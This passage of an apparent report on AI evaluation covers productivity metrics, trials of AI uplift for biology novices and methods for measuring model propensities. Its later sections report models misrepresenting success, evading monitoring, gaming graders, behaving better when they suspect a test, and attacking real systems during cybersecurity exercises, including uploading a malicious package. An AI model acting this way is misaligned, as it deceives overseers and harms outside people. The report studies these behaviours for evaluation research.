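The steady reversal rate suggests that the developers weren't just submitting more broken code. But the firm had made the number of changes a target, and a developer can meet such a target by splitting one large change into two small ones, neither of which is likely to be reversed. The title also points to work that a count of changes leaves out, since colleagues have to review the extra code. The manager would want to know how much more finished work the firm delivered and how many hours it took in total.

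Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured software releases, which are closer to finished work. As MIT Sloan reported in September 2026, they found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match. At the upper end, each release involved more than twice as much coding activity as before.

This could mean that review, testing and deciding what to build now hold developers back, or that each release contains more. Downloads are an even less direct measure of productivity. Users have limited time and need only so many programs, so if every developer releases more software, downloads per release may fall even when the software is better. A company that sells software may care most about downloads, but they are mostly irrelevant to the manager's claim about her team's speed.

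### The case for measuring usefulness

Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, argue that evaluators should judge generative AI by its utility, meaning the change in what people can do because they used it. They collected 28 cases in which good results on benchmarks or similar tests didn't lead to real benefits, and found three recurring mistakes:

- Proxy displacement is treating a convenient measure as if it were the target, such as using the number of coding tests passed to represent secure, maintainable software.
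- Temporal collapse is mistaking good performance with AI for lasting ability, as when students write better essays with a chatbot but learn no more.
- Distributional concealment is letting a good average hide poor results for particular groups.

The cases aren't a random sample of AI systems in use, so they can't show how often benchmarks are misleading. Some don't involve generative AI, such as a hospital's sepsis alarm that missed 67% of patients with sepsis despite good results in internal checks.

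Mondal and Bhardwaj write utility as U = C_after − C_before, where C is a list of measures of what a person can do. The "before" can be the person's ability before she ever used the system, or her ability without it at the time of the second measurement. Suppose a junior programmer can complete 50% of a set of tasks when she first gets an AI assistant. Six months later she completes 80% with it and 55% without it. The assistant now adds 25 points to her score, and her ability without it has risen by 5. But if similar colleagues who never had the assistant went from 50% to 65%, she is probably 10 points less skilled than she would have been without it. Neither version of "before" reveals this loss without a comparison group, which Mondal and Bhardwaj recommend including.

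They illustrate distributional concealment with an invented coding assistant that has a utility of +0.4 for senior engineers, −0.3 for juniors and −0.5 for security review. If 60% of the staff were seniors, 30% juniors and 10% security engineers, the average utility would be +0.10. A company that looked only at this average would adopt the tool even though it would make 40% of its engineers worse off.

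The main objection is that trials are slow and cover few settings. The last participant in the Oxford trial finished in October 2024, and the results appeared in *Nature Medicine* almost 16 months later. A trial may cover only ten medical scenarios or the clinics of one Kenyan company. The conclusion also depends on the outcome chosen in advance. AI Consult looks valuable when judged by diagnostic errors but ineffective when judged by treatment failure within 14 days.

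Mondal and Bhardwaj reply that failures in use can cost more than trials. To reduce the expense, they suggest simulated users and cheap proxy measures, both calibrated against data from real use. They acknowledge that simulated users may share the blind spots of the system under test, and they would not justify a release by simulation alone. The Oxford results support that restriction. Calibration would help, but it requires data from the slow studies that the simulation is meant to replace, and those data may be out of date once the model changes.

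They would keep benchmarks for tracking progress and for low-stakes decisions. For systems with serious consequences, they call good benchmark performance necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" is probably too strong for some uses, since a chatbot with mediocre exam scores could still help patients if it reliably recognized emergencies and clearly told people where to go.

A trial stays useful longer if it records the steps between the system and the outcome, as Bean and colleagues did. Instead of starting with another 1,298 people, a health service considering a newer model could have a hundred people describe the same ten scenarios to it and count how often a relevant condition comes up. If the figure is still near 69%, the model needs to ask better questions. If it has risen to 95%, the health service can concentrate on whether people recognize and follow the right advice.

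## Three kinds of evidence on whether AI helps novices in biology

Trials with users can also test safety claims, such as the claim that AI lets untrained people do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. This worries governments and AI developers because it might help some of those people make a dangerous virus. Researchers have tested the claim by giving models written questions, giving novices written and coding tasks, and putting novices in a real laboratory. All three kinds of study used models from the first half of 2025, including OpenAI's o3, yet the results range from better performance than most experts to no detectable benefit from AI. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from differences in study design.

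### A written test for virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test, which Götting and colleagues released in April 2025, consists of questions about how to solve practical problems in virology experiments. Each question lists several statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. With five statements there are 32 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 3% of the time. In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti notes that o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialities.

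The test directly measures how well a model answers such questions, but it is only a proxy for what a novice could do with the model. As with the medical exam questions in the Oxford trial, experts have already identified the problem and described it in technical language, and nobody has to carry out the advice. Righetti points out that companies used to cite models' below-expert scores on biology tests as a reason to think the risk was low. After the 94% result, they can no longer give that reason.

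### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets of biology-related problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test. The novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some worked with several leading models and the internet, and others with the internet alone.

Novices' odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), though the paper describes them as 4.16 times more accurate. Without AI, accuracy was about 5%, which is odds of 5/95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of about 18%. Accuracy was therefore about three and a half times as high with AI, which is still a large gain.

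On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. However, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices usually had up to 90, so some of the novices' lead may come from the extra time.

The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On a test of molecular biology techniques, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to do better, so many were probably overruling good advice. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model scored 21.1%. But some participants had found questions from that test online, and Zhang and colleagues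 stopped collecting data on it early, so this result is weak evidence that novices can improve on the models' answers.

AI made no clear difference on one long virology task, where novices scored 58.2% without it and 53.4% with it. Both groups had the scientific paper the task was based on. This suggests that much of AI's usual advantage came from finding the relevant knowledge, although the participants' instructions also left out a required section by mistake.

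*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on this study and the laboratory trial, describes both as randomized controlled trials (RCTs) in its subtitle. That term only partly fits Zhang and colleagues' study. They randomly assigned the 47 participants who did the coding tasks, but the answers for the other six sets came from ten people, who alternated between questions with and without AI. Alternating controls for differences in ability, but ten people can't represent novices in general, and some participants had experience evaluating or prompting models. The study is strong evidence that AI helped these novices answer hard biology questions, but it doesn't show precisely how much AI would help others.

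### Novices in a laboratory

Hands-on studies used to be very small. In 2025 Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in which ten people without laboratory experience tried to get bacteria to produce a harmless protein. Those with AI did somewhat better, but the difference could easily be due to chance. If each group had five people, even four successes with AI and one without would not be statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a result at least that favourable to AI about 10% of the time. Such a pilot is mainly useful for learning how to run a larger study.

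*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that larger study. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory run by the nonprofit Active Site. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The novices received goals, equipment and materials but no instructions, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

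The tasks stood in for the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. Hong and colleagues chose the main outcome in advance: completing all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning and producing a harmless virus. The task rates in this table come from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only |
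|---|---|---|
| Using a pipette accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so the AI group would have been ahead if two more of its members had finished.

There are some signs of a benefit. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with AI succeeded at cell culture, compared with 63% of those without (*p* = 0.025). This result is only suggestive, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks separately without correcting for the number of tests. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. This is much weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would provide, because someone who reaches a late step has usually passed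 the earlier ones.

After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability of some benefit at about 86%.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

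The *p*-value for the main outcome was 0.759. This means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about 76% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 76% chance that AI makes no difference.

The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times that of the group without AI, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without AI is 6.6%, the true rate with AI could be from about 1.6% to 17%. The trial is compatible both with AI seriously hindering novices and with AI more than doubling the number who finish.

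The trial's power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, supports the same conclusion. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have required about 75 people per group. The rate they found was much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. By the usual formula, a 90% chance of detecting that effect would require about 440 people per group.

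To support a claim that AI gives no important uplift, an evaluator should decide in advance how much uplift would matter and then check whether the interval excludes it. This trial is reassuring if the smallest increase that matters is threefold, but not if it is 1.5-fold.

The trial is much better evidence about how many novices succeed even with AI. Four of 77 people succeeded, which gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 13% for the success rate. Under these conditions, most novices with access to mid-2025 models did not complete the core tasks, regardless of how much AI helped. A safety official might care more about the success rate than about the ratio, since doubling a very low rate still leaves it low. However, an eight-week trial in one laboratory can't show how many novices would succeed in a year.

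### Why the studies disagree

The studies disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues scored single answers, while Hong and colleagues' main outcome required success at three difficult tasks. An advantage on one step can disappear if people then fail at the next. The AI group finished cell culture about six days sooner, but that didn't help anyone who then got stuck on cloning. So few people completed all three tasks that a moderate benefit could easily have gone undetected.

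Another common explanation is tacit skill, the unwritten know-how that written tests can't measure well. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what a healthy culture or a steady hand looks like. But tacit skill doesn't explain everything, since 55% of novices managed cell culture without AI, even though Hong and colleagues had expected it to be hard because it relies on tacit skill.

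Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, looked for where the cloning task went wrong. With colleagues at the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they read the AI group's lab notebooks and conversations with the models. Before doing any cloning by hand, participants had to choose from a set of supplied DNA pieces and pick a method for joining them. These choices need no manual skill, and a model should be good at them.

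Of the 77 people, 60 requested materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. But many had asked for extra pieces and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 33 were using the right pieces, and 29 of those also had the right method. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on stage was 21% (12 of 56) by the original count but 41% (12 of 29) by the new one.

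By the new count, 31 of the people who failed had a plan that could not have worked, and 17 had one that could. Bad advice therefore seems to have been at least as large an obstacle in this task as poor lab technique. The 41% may be too high as an estimate for everyone, since people who picked the right pieces may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, the reanalysis shows a gap in the written test, which measures troubleshooting but not the ability to choose the right pieces of DNA. Models that could outscore virologists on troubleshooting still gave novices wrong answers about which pieces to use.

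A third explanation is that people used the models poorly. Participants in the laboratory sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, such as a photograph of a culture for the model to comment on. People in Zhang and colleagues' study also often failed to get answers that the models could give. Like participants in the Oxford trial, novices may leave out important details or fail to recognize a wrong answer. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that heavier users did better at cell culture, but this doesn't rule out a benefit from more skilful use. People who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit.

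These explanations have different implications for safety. If bad advice was the main obstacle, better models could remove it quickly. Better interfaces or more practice could help people who use the models poorly, but written advice would do less for someone who lacks manual skill. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026), by SecureBio scientists, argues that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so biosecurity professionals shouldn't rely on inexperience for protection. The cell culture result partly supports this argument. The low success rates at cloning and virus production suggest that inexperience still kept many people from succeeding within eight weeks, although the cloning failures also reflect bad advice.

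### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports the forecasts of 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The last column here shows the ratio of the two median forecasts.

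| Group | Internet only | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters clearly overestimated how many novices with AI would finish, since their forecast of 27% is far above the trial's interval of 2% to 13%. It is less certain that they overestimated the uplift, because their ratio of 2.3 is inside the trial's interval, which runs up to 2.62. The virologists were furthest off on the completion rates, perhaps because the tasks are routine for them. But they predicted the smallest relative gain, and their ratio of 1.3 is close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues' statistical model estimated for the core tasks. This may be a coincidence, but a forecaster can be wrong about how hard the work is and still have a reasonable view of how much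 AI helps.

The institute also asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. After 65 of the forecasters learned the trial's results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%.

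This small change is reasonable, even though the result surprised most of the forecasters, because the trial left a moderate uplift possible and laboratory skill is only one of the things someone would need to cause an outbreak. The forecasters also treated laboratory skill as only one factor when they answered a hypothetical question. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, their median estimate of the outbreak risk would be 0.7% rather than 0.3%, so a fivefold uplift in the laboratory would roughly double the estimated risk. These figures show how people reason from a trial to a risk, but they are opinions, and there are no data on outbreaks to check them against.

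Their estimates also moved closer together, but this can't be attributed to the trial alone, because they had seen each other's forecasts as well as the results.

### Are novices the right people to test?

Some critics think the trial studied the wrong group. A trained biologist knows what to ask and can recognize a bad answer, so she would benefit from a better model sooner than a novice would. By the time a trial detects uplift among novices, experts may have had dangerous help for years. Past attackers often had scientific training. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in science, and US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks.

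Defenders of novice trials reply that there are far more novices. Suppose that one person in a million would try to cause mass death if they could. That is 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. The danger from each group also depends on how likely its members are to succeed, and the two groups would be equally dangerous if a trained biologist were 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice. That could be true if a novice's chance of completing the whole project is close to zero, but the advantage of expertise shrinks as AI gets better at replacing it. The example also assumes that trained people are no more likely than novices to have such intentions.

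Both groups therefore seem worth testing. A trial with experts could give an early warning, and one with novices could show whether the number of capable people is about to grow enormously. Novices are easier to study because they all have almost no experience. Experts differ so much that a small trial could put most of the best ones in the same group by chance. One solution is to have each expert do two matched tasks in random order, one with AI and one without, and compare her two results. Righetti wants researchers to start piloting studies of expert teams now, but warns that success at new research is harder to define than success at an established task.

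Some evidence on experts exists, but only for written plans. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans in response to tasks based on catastrophic biological scenarios. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average and those with only the internet scored 0.37, but reviewers judged none of the plans fully workable. As with novices, a better plan on paper might not lead to better work in the lab.

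### Would a determined user do better?

Another criticism is that the trial may have understated what AI makes possible. Participants worked four hours a day, had only four hours of training in using AI and couldn't study the tasks at home. Someone determined to succeed could spend months learning to use the models and build or buy software that makes them more useful. Hong and colleagues accept that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

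In other ways, the trial made the work easier than it would be in reality. Participants had an equipped laboratory, all the materials, and AI models with their safety filters switched off. They didn't have to connect the separate tasks into one project, and the cloning task was simpler than in ordinary research. Righetti says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world.

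A trial's rules can affect the success rate and the uplift differently. This trial barred both groups from posting questions on forums or contacting other people. Allowing this would probably have raised completion rates, but it might have reduced the measured uplift, because people without AI would have had another source of advice. Giving participants more time could also change either number. An evaluator could test the criticism about determined users by adding a third group that gets several weeks of training in using AI and a large bonus for success. If that group did much better than ordinary AI users, the original result would be a poor guide to what a motivated person could do.

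### What newer models change

Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so for now the evidence on newer models comes from proxies. Active Site plans to repeat its study. The forecasters expected about 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that misled participants, and cope better with badly written questions. This makes a larger uplift in a new trial plausible, particularly in cloning. But choosing the right materials is only one step, and models still struggle to design a whole experiment. On *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of complete cloning plans, GPT-6 Astra scored highest overall, at 30.6%. Many of its failed plans were nearly right, with errors that an experienced biologist would catch by routine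 checks.

GPT-6 Astra did better with repeated attempts, producing at least one acceptable plan for 36 of 50 planning tasks when given ten tries at each. An expert might be able to pick out an acceptable plan, but a novice might not, so the model could help the expert considerably more. In that case, a best-of-ten score would overstate how much the model helps a novice.

Other new tests are meant to be closer to everyday laboratory work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) found that models did relatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence and worse at tasks that call for an expert's sense of the best approach. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in which models interpret raw data, including ambiguous images and failed experiments, instead of the tidy figures in published papers. These tests should detect some of the bad advice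 that earlier ones missed. But they still don't test whether a novice can understand the advice and carry it out, so a high score would be a reason to repeat the laboratory trial but could not replace it.

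## Measuring how a model tends to behave

The biology trials measured capability, but many safety claims are about tendencies, such as how often a model deceives its users, pursues a task recklessly or complies with harmful requests. One success is enough to show that a model can break into a network, but a claim about honesty is about how often a model lies under real conditions, which a single lie can't establish.

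*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), by the testing organisation Apollo Research, distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. In 2024 Apollo showed in controlled settings that leading models could scheme, meaning covertly pursue goals their developers didn't intend. It now asks whether models ever try to subvert their developers' controls when nobody has set them up to do so. No number of clean tests can prove that a model never does this, though a single real attempt would disprove it.

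The two kinds of claim also require different test conditions. Pushing a model as hard as in a capability test shows how it behaves under that pressure, which may be rare in ordinary use.

The benchmark's designer also has to choose whether to measure how often a behavior occurs per reply or per conversation. If a model misleads the user in 0.1% of its replies, independently each time, then about 5% of 50-reply conversations (1 − 0.999⁵⁰) contain at least one misleading reply, and a developer could truthfully report either figure.

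### Asking, staging and observing

The simplest design is to ask the model what it would do. This uses the model's answers as a proxy for its behaviour, so the evaluator has to assume that the model acts as it says. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that this assumption often failed for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model frequently attacked people, even though it said, when asked directly about the same situations, that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Questions like these may mostly measure whether a model knows the right answer, which more capable models usually do.

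A second design is to stage a situation in which the model could misbehave and record what it does. The AI Security Institute, for example, simulates work inside an AI company to see whether models sabotage safety research. This measures behaviour directly, but only in the situations staged. Applying the result to other situations requires evidence that behaviour in the staged situations predicts behaviour in the others, and safety tests with the same label often rank models differently.

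Situations that encourage misbehavior are also far more common in staged tests than in ordinary work. Suppose a model misbehaves in 30% of staged cases, and a comparable case comes up in one of every 10,000 real sessions. The model would then misbehave in about 0.003% of real sessions. Evaluators can often measure the 30%, but they rarely know how often comparable cases come up in real use.

Records of real use avoid that problem. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Selena Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, from a public dataset and from her own organisation, Transluce. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and seriously evaded monitoring in about 2%. In one case, an agent reported that it had converted a set of software tests after deleting one it couldn't convert. With this many sessions, the margin of error on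 a 2% rate is only about 0.3 percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether these users resemble others. Such records also exist only after people have started using the model, which is too late for a decision about release.

### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to get similar evidence before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take conversations that users had with an earlier model and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and a grading model checks it for misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast for the new model. After release, they check the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations.

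The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including disallowed sexual content and lying about tool use. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although they had updated the method after the model's release. The forecasts for earlier models were retrospective. The study excluded business customers, users who opted out of data sharing, and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to them.

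They compared the replays with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. When a rate changed by at least 1.5 times from one model to the next, the replays correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. A set of difficult prompts can be useful for finding failures and still be close to chance at predicting whether those failures will become more common.

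The replays did less well against a simpler forecast, that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the replays were closer to the actual rate on only 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and no better on average. Across 60 forecasts, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but much of this is probably because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, a pattern that would also appear in last year's rates. The replays were closer than the simpler forecast on 8 of the 11 kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. A developer can't know beforehand which rates will change this much, though those are also the ones she most needs to forecast.

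The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 continue its own real conversations, so any remaining difference had to come from the replay setup. The setup caused most of the large errors, and without its faults the largest would have been a factor of about 2.5. Changes in users' habits therefore mattered less than one might expect, at least over these few months.

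The forecast and the outcome also depend on the same grader. If the grader misses some form of deception before release, it will probably miss it afterwards too, and the forecast will look accurate even though both figures are too low.

Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's records, so the study also used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 with OpenAI's records to 2.44 with WildChat. Replaying WildChat conversations correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That's weak, but an outsider could use it as a rough check on a developer's own figures.

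Agent sessions are harder to replay because the agent's actions change files and other systems. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator was given the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. That is close to the 50% expected if the judging model could not tell the two apart.

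### When no failures appear

Suppose a model goes through 1,000 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The model could therefore fail up to about 0.3% of the time, or roughly 3,000 times in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but an evaluator can't tell from these trials. The upper bound for *n* clean trials is about 3/*n*, so ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million clean trials.

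The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use and that the grader catches every failure. Each assumption can be badly wrong. If the grader catches only 60% of failures, the bound rises from 0.3% to 0.5% (0.3%/0.6). If the 1,000 trials are 50 scenarios run 20 times each, and a model that fails a scenario fails it nearly every time, the evaluator has only 50 independent observations. The bound is then about 5.8%, and running the same scenarios more often won't lower it.

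Even OpenAI's samples are too small to reliably include rare catastrophic failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. Replaying one million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including it.

They suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the distortion. Say 1% of conversations give the model access to somebody's accounts, and nearly all the serious failures happen there. The evaluator takes half of her million replays from this group and finds 25 failures in 500,000, a rate of 0.005%. Multiplying by the group's 1% share gives an overall rate of one in two million. An ordinary sample of a million would probably have contained one such failure or none. But she has to know which conversations are risky, and a new model with new tools may fail in conversations that used to be harmless.

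### Extrapolating to rarer failures

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) uses each query's probability of producing a bad behaviour, which a count of failures doesn't capture. A model's replies vary, so a query has some probability of producing the behaviour even if the behaviour doesn't appear when the evaluator runs the query once. For a particular harmful answer, the evaluator can calculate this probability from the probabilities that the model gives to each successive token. Some queries are much more likely to produce a failure than others, and how quickly the probabilities rise among the worst queries in the test gives an idea of how likely the worst query in a much larger set would be to produce one.

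The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel. If *p* is the failure probability of the worst query among *n*, the forecast has the form

−ln *p* = *c* × *n*^(−*k*)

They estimate the constants from the ten test queries with the highest failure probabilities.

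This simplified example uses invented numbers and only two of the ten worst queries. Among 1,000 test queries, the worst has a failure probability of 0.1% and the tenth worst 0.01%. The tenth worst of 1,000 is about as extreme as the worst of 100, so as the number of queries grows from 100 to 1,000, −ln *p* for the worst query falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. If it keeps falling by a quarter with every tenfold increase, the forecast is as follows.

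| Queries | −ln *p* | Failure probability of the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.91 | 5% |

An evaluator who ran each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no failures. But she can infer from the extrapolation that a million users' queries may include one that produces the behaviour about one time in 20.

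The forecast is sensitive to the failure probability of the worst test query, though. If that probability were 0.05%, the last figure in the table would be 1.4%. If it were 0.2%, the figure would be 15%. Using ten queries reduces this sensitivity, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts still depend on which extreme queries happen to be in the test set.

The assumptions matter at least as much. The test queries have to come from the same population as users' queries, and the trend has to continue far beyond the data. A failure that only a new tool or an unusual kind of request can trigger may not show up in ordinary queries. The model also has to behave the same way in the test as in use, and if it doesn't, more sampling can't correct the result.

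### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, and the test then measures how it behaves when it thinks it is being tested.

To measure how recognisable tests are, Williams and colleagues showed records of GPT-5.2's behaviour to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each came from a test or from real use. They also checked how often the model's written reasoning covered how somebody would oversee or grade it.

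| Source of the record | Judged to be a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for exploiting faulty graders | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 29% |

GPT-5.2 found replays about as hard to recognise as tests as it did real conversations, which is the biggest advantage of replays over staged situations. A more capable model might notice cues that GPT-5.2 missed, however. The middle column also measures only whether a model can spot a test when asked, not whether it would do so unprompted or act differently as a result.

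Training can also raise evaluation awareness. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes a training run in which awareness rose from 2% early on to 20.6% late in the run. It also says that some alignment training at least doubled awareness in OpenAI's o3. So if a model misbehaves less in tests after safety training, the developer can't be sure how much of the improvement will carry over to real use.

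In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation (AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A little arithmetic shows how much this could matter. If the model suspects a test in a share *a* of scenarios, the measured rate is

*a* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it doesn't)

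A hypothetical model suspects a test in 95% of scenarios and misbehaves in 3% of all scenarios. If suspicion makes no difference, its rate of misbehaviour when it doesn't suspect a test is also 3%. If it misbehaves only when it doesn't suspect a test, that rate is 3%/0.05, or 60%. If it misbehaves only when it does suspect one, perhaps because it thinks nobody can get hurt, the rate is zero. All three rates are compatible with the measured 3%, so that figure alone can't support a claim about how the model behaves in use.

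To narrow the range, an evaluator has to measure how a model's behaviour changes when it suspects a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment of this kind on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic says is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards. In a coding environment that tempts models to cheat, Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs. When the prompt opened by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, it cheated in 7%. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's rate, which fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and covers only one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. An explicit announcement is also a stronger cue than most tests contain. Still, the result is direct evidence that Fable 5.2's behaviour can depend on whether it thinks it is being tested.

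Anthropic has also looked for such effects inside the model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cites the company's finding that in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, internal signals linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. This measure is stricter than the one behind the institute's 96%, which includes cases where the model only considered the possibility. cheema objects that Anthropic acknowledges that test awareness affects its confidence in the model's safety, but doesn't say whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. The objection seems fair, because anyone who wants to correct a test result for awareness needs this information.

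### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026 several models attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests, which gave their developers a rare chance to compare test results with behaviour that had real consequences. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, covers four incidents and seven test runs. The instructions described Claude's environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left Claude connected to the internet.

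Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 identified a company as real but still attacked it because it had the same name as the exercise's fictional target. An internal research model broke into outside accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. In most reruns from earlier points, it continued. The fourth incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A later automated search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious.

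In July, Anthropic described the incidents it then knew about as closer to operational failures, because the models kept calling their surroundings a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on the models' stated beliefs. When it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding context, they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic also edited the transcript to make it clearer that the surroundings were real. Mythos 5 then acknowledged more often that it might cause harm, but it behaved much the same and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued the task recklessly.

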